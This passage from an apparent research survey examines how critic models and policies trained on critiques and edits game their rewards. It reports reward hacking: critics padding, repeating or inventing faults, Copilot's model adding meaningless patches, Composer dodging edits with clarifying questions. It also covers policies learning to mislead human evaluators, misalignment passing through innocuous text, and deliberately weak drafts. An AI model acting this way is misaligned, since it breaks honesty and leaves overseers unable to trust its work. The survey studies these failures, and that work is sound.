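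$$\mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y^*] - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x') + \epsilon} > \tau\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the solver's answer, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PPL is perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by the probability of that token. If a separate model gives the right answer a probability of 2% given the original question and 50% given the new one, perplexity falls from 50 to 2. The ratio is 25, and the penalty applies if the threshold $\tau$ is below 25. The check takes one pass through the model, so it uses much less compute than asking a judge whether the answer has leaked.

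The same test could compare perplexity with and without a critique, though this application is an inference. It works badly for edits, because a penalty strict enough to stop leaks would also penalize correct edits that have to contain the answer. In the train example, the correct edit replaces "3 hours 25 minutes" with the answer, "2 hours 35 minutes".

The harm depends on what the policy learns from the revision. If a critic writes only "the answer is 2 hours 35 minutes", the policy may change the final figure but keep a faulty line of working above it. A verifier that checks only the figure would pass this revision, and a policy that imitated it would learn to write bad working followed by a correct answer it couldn't have reached. The critic would also get no practice at finding errors in problems it can't solve. Checking whether the working supports the new answer would catch such revisions,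 whereas penalizing critiques that reveal the answer would also discard good edits.

### Rewarding resemblance to human critiques

Most writing has no reference answer to check it against, so researchers have tried using human critiques as the standard. Their critics are generative reward models, which compare two answers, write a critique of both and choose the better one. Training usually rewards only the choice. A model that guesses is right half the time, so worthless critiques often earn the full reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with those people had written for the HelpSteer3 dataset. When the models chose the right answer, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for one 7-billion-parameter reward model.

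Researchers added a bonus for critiques that resembled the human-written one. At first they measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce a huge number of criticisms, and its reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell.

Recall gives no reason to leave anything out. If a person made three points and a model lists 20, including those three, its recall is 100%. Precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's, is only 15%. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which combines the two:

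$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The long list now scores 26%, while a critique that makes just two of the three points scores 80%.

In longer runs, the model got around this as well by repeating the same criticism, which raised the similarity reward while the model's choices between answers got worse. Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition raised the reward, but counting each copy as a separate match could have done so. If one of four points matches, precision is 25%, but with ten copies of that point alongside the other three, it is 77%. They responded by telling the model that measures similarity to check for repetition first.

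With these repairs, the bonus raised accuracy on all seven benchmarks compared with rewarding the choice alone, including from 71.3% to 73.8% on HelpSteer3. The researchers also used both critics as reward models to train policies for 100 steps. Averaged over four judges, the policy trained with the new critic won 52% of comparisons and the other policy won 39%. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers. A hundred steps may be too few for a new exploit to emerge, since the repetition appeared only late in training.

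Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replaced the similarity measure with a checklist. A separate model, trained on human critiques, lists the points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the three counts, the score is

$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Repeating a point can't raise this score, because each item on the checklist counts once. But complaints that aren't on the checklist don't enter the formula. A critique that matches three of four points and misses the fourth scores 86%, even if it also invents ten faults. The critic earns this credit only if it also chooses the better answer, a condition meant to discourage gaming. An invented fault therefore lowers its score only when it leads the critic to choose the worse answer.

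The critic's output was about as long as that of critics trained in other ways, so there was no sign that it padded its critiques. In a 12-billion-parameter model, 17.1% of correct choices came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.8% without the checklist score in the reward. Better evidence than the judges' preferences comes from IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. The policy scored 84.8% before training, 87.1% after training with the checklist-trained critic, and 83.7% after training with a critic rewarded only for its choices.

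### Rewarding the number of edits

A reward for edits can also go wrong when it includes a minimum standard of quality. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft teams, describes a model that predicts a programmer's next changes and returns them as patches. Its output is a list of edits, though it isn't a critic of another model's answers. The teams tried a bonus for longer lists because returning several patches at once saves time: the editor can show the later ones without calling the model again.

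A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. In one version of the reward, a response with two patches got an extra 0.1 and a response with three or more got an extra 0.2, as long as the format was valid and the judge's score was at least 0.7. A response with only one patch lost 0.1. Under this rule, a response with one excellent patch and a judge's score of 0.9 gets 0.8, while a response with three mediocre patches and a score of 0.7 gets 0.9. The model learned to add meaningless patches, such as trivial comments.

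The teams compared nine versions of the model trained with some form of bonus and nine trained without one. The median number of edits was 1.41 with a bonus and 1.33 without. On their main offline benchmark, the median acceptance rate was 30.7% with a bonus and 34.4% without, and invalid patches were more common with a bonus. But the rejection rate was slightly lower with a bonus, and the two groups differed in other ways. The teams make no statistical claims from this comparison. They dropped the bonus because of what they saw in the outputs, and left the number of patches to the judge.

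Their training data also included cases where the right response was no edit, and any edit earned a reward of 0. These cases made up about a fifth of the examples in the first phase of reinforcement learning. Developers could train a critic the same way, by giving it sound answers and rewarding it for leaving them alone.

### Rewarding persuasive fault-finding

People can reward a critic for finding faults without basing the reward on how many it finds, but the critic may still overclaim. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one. They also compared critiques, and the researchers trained CriticGPT against a reward model fitted to those comparisons. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human reviewers. On code with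 naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust this by sampling many critiques and picking the one with the highest value of

$$r(x,y,c) + \lambda k,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$ of code $y$, and $k$ is the number of passages that the critique highlights as faulty. A larger $\lambda$ led to more real bugs found and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, because they could reject its false claims.

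A policy that revises automatically provides no such check. Suppose a critic finds 80% of real bugs and invents one in 20% of sound programs. If 10% of programs have a bug, out of 100 programs the critic flags 8 that need fixing and 18 that don't, so more than two-thirds of its edits would address imaginary problems. These figures are illustrative, but models have given up correct programs to satisfy false criticism when researchers showed them faulty tests. In debate training, a critic without a word limit won by writing at greater length. A critic that proposes edits would make unnecessary changes to the answer if it learned the same habit.

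### Scoring the critique and the revision together

In open-ended writing, a judge can stand in for the missing answer key. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reward a critique according to how often a judge prefers the revisions that follow it. With $M$ revisions $y'_j$ of an answer $y$, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s(y'_j,y),$$

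where $s$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. They compared this with training on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. For a critic built from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred the revisions to the original answers 75.8% of the time before training. The figure rose to 84.3% with the reward for revisions but fell to 72.9% with training on preferred critiques. The judge evidently liked critiques that were of little help to the model doing the revising. For three of the four other critics, training on preferred critiques did help, though less than the reward for revisions.

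A judge that sees only the answers can't tell whether the critique caused the improvement, because a capable policy may improve its answer whatever the critique says. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a score called TAIScore, for which the judge reads the request, the original answer, the critique and the revision. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. It also checks that the critique and revision still fit the request, then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward.

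They tested the resulting critic before training the policy. In each case, Qwen3-8B revised the same answers, which averaged 72.33 out of 100 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the policy | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | 0.55 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120b as critic | 1.49 |
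| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of the revision | 2.11 |
| TAIScore critic | 2.78 |

Nearly half the gain from the critic rewarded for revisions would have occurred without any critique. GRPO reduces this problem because it compares critiques of the same answer with one another. The remaining problem is mostly noise in deciding which critique deserves the credit. The swapped critique is a useful control because it has the style of a good critique but refers to the wrong answer. It helped less than no critique.

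The TAIScores came from gpt-oss-120b, which had treated an invented usage policy as real when Liu and colleagues used it as a gold evaluator. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. The reward is therefore unlikely to reflect one model's quirks, but two judges can still share a weakness. Human ratings provide better evidence. The researchers trained policies to prefer the revisions to the originals, then had three annotators compare the policies' answers to 50 prompts. The annotators preferred the TAIScore policy on 35 prompts and the policy trained with the untrained gpt-oss-120b critic on seven, and most of the rest were ties. The test compared finished policies, so it doesn't show whether longer training against this score would lead to gaming.

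### Critics that train alongside the policy

A critic trained on a weak policy's mistakes may be of little use once the policy stops making them. Kim and colleagues tested this by alternating between training the critic and training the policy for three rounds, using the same total data as a single round. The policy scored 76.72 on the writing benchmark, compared with 75.96 with the fixed TAIScore critic. Annotators preferred the policy trained in alternating rounds on 36 of 50 prompts and the fixed-critic policy on five. A critic trained with a different model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama, raised the Qwen3-8B policy's score to only 74.62, so a critic may learn to give advice that suits one particular model.

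A model that scores critiques can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues trained one to predict the human-similarity reward for data without human critiques. This model grew less accurate as the critic's writing changed, unless they kept updating it on new critiques.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, update the policy and critic at every step. Their system, ECHO, trains agents for tasks such as online shopping and web research. If an attempt scores $s_o$ before the critique and $s_r$ afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

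$$\ln\!\left(\frac{1 - s_o + \eta}{1 - s_r + \eta}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The formula gives more credit for improving attempts that are already good. With $\eta = 0.05$, going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.41, while going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. Successive gains also add up to exactly what a single large improvement would earn, so the critic can't increase its reward by splitting one correction into several. A revision that makes the attempt worse costs as much as the opposite change would earn.

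A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 77.9 across four kinds of task with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was in web research, from 33.3 to 47.3. The GRPO runs used no critic, so these comparisons don't separate the benefit of updating the critic from that of having one, though the researchers also report that a frozen critic's feedback became less useful as the policy improved.

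ECHO trains the critic alongside the model it critiques, which keeps the critic up to date, but both models gain when the score rises, so the critic isn't an opponent as it would be in debate. If a flawed reward model supplied that score, a critic that suggested exploits would earn more reward than one that warned against them. The reward formula could increase this risk because it gives the most credit near the top of the scale, where a flawed reward model is likely to be least reliable when gamed. These are inferences from the reward, and the ECHO experiments didn't test them.

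### Traits that pass through harmless text

A critic's revisions can pass on unwanted traits even if the critic isn't gaming the reward and every edit is correct. Some of these traits are visible, such as the flourishes that GPT-4-turbo added to Llama's answers along with its corrections. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that a model can also pass on traits through text that appears unrelated to them.

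Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Misalignment also spread this way. The researchers took number sequences from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of ordinary questions.

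The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models. It did appear between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which seem to have started from the same parameters. The mathematics explains why a shared start matters. Suppose two models begin with identical parameters, and a small training step towards some trait moves the teacher's parameters in direction $d$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the parameters alter the outputs on the training text. To first order, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by a multiple of $Jd$. One step of imitation moves the student's parameters by a multiple of $J^\top J d$, and

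$$d \cdot J^\top J d = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the trait, whatever the text is about. If the teacher and student start from different parameters, the direction that produced the trait in the teacher need not produce it in the student.

Applying this to edits is an inference, because the experiments trained models on text that the teacher had written in full. The finding is most relevant when the critic writes the revision and has the same base model as the policy. Filtering the edits for correctness wouldn't remove the trait, because an edit can transmit it without containing any errors. Small edits should transmit less of it, because the policy wrote most of the text. Using a critic from another model family should reduce the risk further, although that critic's visible habits could still spread.

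Many critics start from the same base model as the policy but leave the rewriting to the policy, as in most of the experiments above that trained critics through revisions. The policy doesn't imitate the critic's words, but the critique still shapes what it writes. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows how this kind of influence can do harm. The experimenters gave a model coding tasks along with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They threw away every solution that cheated, removed the prompt from the remaining examples, and trained the model on them. The model then cheated more often than before. The honest solutions came with reasoning that focused unusually heavily on passing the tests, and the model appears to have learned to reason the same way.

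Training on revisions follows the same steps when the policy writes answers with a critique in view, a filter keeps the good answers, and the policy learns to produce them without the critique. A critique that focused on what a grader rewards could therefore teach the policy to reason about the grader, even if every revision that passed the filter was correct. This too is an inference, and the effect may be much weaker with an ordinary critique, which doesn't openly encourage cheating as the experiment's prompt did. Rezaei and colleagues trained only on the final answer because their models kept mentioning the rubric in their reasoning. Doing the same here would keep reasoning about the grader out of the training text, though it wouldn't stop traits like those that passed through lists of numbers.

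## How can the model being revised exploit its critic?

A policy can exploit a critic even if the critic has learned no bad habits. It can take advantage of flaws the critic misses, a reward for how much revision improves its draft, or a reward for needing few edits. Experiments have repeatedly shown that judges and people miss flaws, and one company's coding model learned to avoid making edits. A policy could also write weak drafts on purpose to leave more room for improvement, but this is so far only a theoretical concern, and it didn't happen in the best-known experiment with an improvement reward.

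### Flaws that the critic misses

A critic may leave a flaw unedited because it didn't detect the flaw or because it couldn't describe what was wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI separated these two failures in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained one model to summarise a passage on a given topic, judge whether a summary was flawed, and write critiques. Because the same model did all three jobs, better performance on one couldn't be explained simply by greater knowledge of the passage.

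They compared the two abilities by using each to choose between two summaries. In one test, the model picked the summary it considered less likely to be flawed. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how valid and severe the critiques were, and the summary with the milder criticism won. With $Q_D$ and $Q_C$ for the average quality of the chosen summaries, the gap between recognising and articulating flaws is

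$$Q_D - Q_C.$$

The gap was positive for summaries and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. It was also positive for a logic task, but negative for addition and reading comprehension. A positive gap is more striking because the person's check gave critiques an advantage. But some of what the model recognised may not have been flaws it could name. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might have identified individual writers by their style and learned whose summaries tended to be worse.

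Scores have one advantage over edits. A scalar reward model can lower an answer's score without identifying what is wrong with it, whereas a critic has to find the problem before it can propose a change. People found deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them, so more than half of the flaws went unnoticed even with critiques.

Models have since become much better at solving problems, but they can still be poor at checking solutions. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the final answer. They removed a premise, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step or made the argument circular. Nine reasoning models then graded the results. Each could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 recognised only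 51.6% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, recognised 83.4%.

In one case, a solution justified its answer with an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain. 195 people solved 80.8% of a set of easier problems and recognised 74.5% of the damaged solutions. Both people and models had particular trouble noticing missing steps.

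The correct final answer was part of the reason the models approved flawed solutions. In four open-weight models, the researchers replaced the internal activations for the correct answer with those for a wrong one, without changing the reasoning. This reversed 52% to 86% of the mistaken approvals. They also trained a simple classifier to detect flawed reasoning from a model's activations. It was about 89% accurate on solutions the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on those it had wrongly approved. In those cases, the model seems not to have detected the flaw at all, so a score from the same model would probably miss it too.

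These solutions were fixed, so the experiment shows that the blind spots exist but not that a policy would learn to exploit them. Policies did learn to exploit judges' blind spots in several of the experiments above, but in each case a score rewarded the exploit. Whether a policy would do the same against a critic that only proposes edits is still a matter of argument.

### Becoming convincing without becoming correct

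People can be fooled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on two tasks with known answers. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each argument, with the story available, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

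The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one trained on general human preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly matched how people checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
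| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The policies learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

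Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce part of this study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and their findings cast doubt on the cause of the effect it reported. The training code had cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models were given none of the story. For most questions, neither the policy nor its reward model had the information needed to identify the right answer, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

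Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but restored the stories and used a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it ended at about 50% in the original study. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but does not fully explain why accuracy originally fell as the reward rose.

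Wen replied that the study limited information by design, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the published study didn't mention the restriction. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The finding that people were misled therefore stands for the policies Wen and colleagues tested, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces policies that mislead people.

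An editing critic without the story would have the same problem as the reward model. It could improve the argument for a wrong answer but could not detect the error. Giving the critic the source material may therefore matter more than whether it returns a score or an edit.

### Weak drafts and the reward for improvement

Rewarding a policy for improvement creates a different problem. If the policy writes a draft $y$, revises it into $y'$ after a critique, and receives $R(x,y') - R(x,y)$ as its reward for the whole process, it has an incentive to write bad drafts that are easy to repair.

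| Draft | Quality of draft | Quality of revision | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Careless | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the model is rewarded only for how much the critic's edits improve its draft, a careless draft that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 earns three times the reward of a careful one that goes from 0.7 to 0.9. If developers later use the model without the critic, users get answers worth 0.2 instead of 0.7. Adding a reward for the revision's quality helps only if the improvement bonus is small. With a total reward of $R(x,y') + \alpha[R(x,y') - R(x,y)]$, where $y$ is the draft and $y'$ is its revision, the careful draft earns $0.9 + 0.2\alpha$ and the careless one $0.8 + 0.6\alpha$, so the careless draft earns more once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25.

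The same subtraction is harmless when only the critic receives the reward, because the critic can't change the draft. It is also harmless in Song and colleagues' method, which gives the policy no credit for lowering the average reward of its first attempts.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method that uses an improvement bonus but no separate critic. The model answers a question, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and tries again. A program checks both attempts against the known answer and gives them rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, each 1 or 0.

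They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, which failed in the opposite way from the example. The model's first and second attempts both became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model learned to give its best answer immediately and leave it unchanged, which can earn as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. In stage one, training improves the model's second attempts while a KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. In stage two, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the reward for the second, with $\alpha = 10$. The total reward is therefore 11 when the model corrects a wrong answer, compared with 2 when it is correct both times.

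If training had credited the first attempt with that total, it would have rewarded the model for starting with a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so the bonus couldn't directly affect the first attempt. For any given first attempt, the bonus raised the difference in reward between a right and a wrong revision from 1 to 11.

They also tried passing 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, with $\alpha = 1$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the first attempt's credit was then

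$$r_1 + 0.8\,[\,r_2 + (r_2 - r_1)\,] = 0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2.$$

A correct draft still earned slightly more reward than a wrong one, and the model again learned to leave its answers unchanged. More generally, if training passes a share $\gamma$ of the later reward back to the draft, the weight on $r_1$ is $1 - \gamma\alpha$. A wrong draft earns more than a correct one only when $\gamma\alpha$ exceeds 1, and neither of these settings met that condition.

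The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Reward for a single attempt | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The bonus improved second attempts without noticeably worsening first attempts. On a programming benchmark, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4% after SCoRe, a difference of only two problems out of 164. Crediting a draft for its later improvement can be expected to encourage weak drafts, but SCoRe doesn't provide an example of this.

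Scoring only the unaided answer removes the incentive. The model trained this way had the highest first-attempt accuracy in the table, but its revisions made its answers worse on average. Developers who plan to discard the critic have little reason to reward improvement. Those who want a model that can revise its own work can still reward improvement safely if they don't apply the bonus to the draft.

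### Answers that attract few edits

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts before using them, which gives developers many edits at no extra cost. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework that aims to reduce the amount of editing over time. When a user changes answer $y$ into $y'$, PRELUDE measures the change by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

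After a substantial edit, the method has GPT-4 write a short description of what the user seems to prefer, such as bullet points or an informal tone. For the next task, it adds descriptions from similar documents to GPT-4's prompt, without retraining the model. Over 200 tasks, this reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In a small comparison of 15 pairs, people preferred the method's summaries to the best alternative's 73.3% of the time.

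An answer can receive fewer edits and still be worse, though. Suppose one answer contains a wrong date that takes three tokens to correct, and 90% of users correct it. That is an average of 2.7 edited tokens per user. Another answer rests on a false assumption that takes 120 tokens to repair, and only 2% of users repair it. That average is 2.4, so the answer with the more serious error looks better. A vague answer that gives no date might receive no edits at all.

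The PRELUDE experiments couldn't reveal this problem. GPT-4 played the user and edited every answer that didn't match a hidden preference, however long the correction. In a later test, three people were also told to edit anything that didn't match the preference. Real users can decide that a correction isn't worth their time. The language model's parameters also stayed fixed, so it had no long training run in which to learn to avoid edits.

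*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers training on the edit cost directly. Its reinforcement learning method learns to predict the edit cost of an answer, then assumes the highest cost consistent with past edits. This discourages the policy from moving to unfamiliar answers whose cost the predictor might underestimate, although the calculation is usually impractical. The method wouldn't help with the false assumption in the example, because the low cost there is accurate. The theory also defines the best policy as the one with the lowest edit cost after a KL penalty, so its guarantees cover editing rather than quality.

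Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

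This is close to the vague answer in the example, since Composer avoided a bad result by giving users nothing to reject. Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to get away with in a real product, because users who need working code will complain. Complaints are a good defence against an assistant that keeps asking questions, but a much weaker one against mistakes users don't notice or don't bother to fix.

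A reward can also make it sensible to suggest less. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains the model that predicts a programmer's next change. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

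$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model should therefore stay silent when $p$ is below 25%. After training with a more complex version, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which is what the developers intended. But the acceptance rate could also rise this way if the model had stopped attempting difficult changes.

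GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar concern about Copilot. Its developers realised that optimising for acceptance rate alone could favour many short, simple suggestions, so they began to optimise for the amount of accepted text that stays in the user's code as well. An early version trained with reinforcement learning then had the opposite problem and padded its suggestions with comments, much as Copilot's editing model added meaningless patches when it earned a bonus for more edits.

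Text that stays in the code may be correct or contain a mistake that nobody has found. None of these companies reported whether mistakes that users left alone became more common. Models have therefore been observed avoiding commitment to escape a penalty, but the idea that they would make errors that are too much work to correct is still only an argument.

### What imitation removes

A policy trained only to imitate revisions has no incentive to write weak drafts or avoid edits, because the imitation loss includes neither the draft's score nor the number of changes. If the critic leaves a vague draft unedited, that draft still becomes a training example, but training doesn't favour it over a specific one.

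Flaws that the critic misses remain, but they don't become more common as long as every answer stays in the training data. However, developers might keep only the answers the critic didn't edit, assuming those are the best.

Suppose 80% of the policy's answers are sound, 10% have flaws that the critic catches, and 10% have flaws that it always misses. The critic also makes harmless but unnecessary edits to a fifth of the sound answers. If the policy imitates every revision, it still produces the hidden flaws 10% of the time. If developers instead discard every answer that the critic edited, they turn its edits into a pass/fail score. They lose a fifth of the sound answers but none of those with hidden flaws, whose share rises to 13.5%. After ten rounds, with the policy matching its training data each time, that share reaches 54%.

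Imitation can also teach a model to stop revising. In the SCoRe study, Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate corrections of wrong solutions, along with examples in which a correct solution stayed correct. The model then scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. A model that has learned to leave its answers alone will keep even the flaws that a critic finds.
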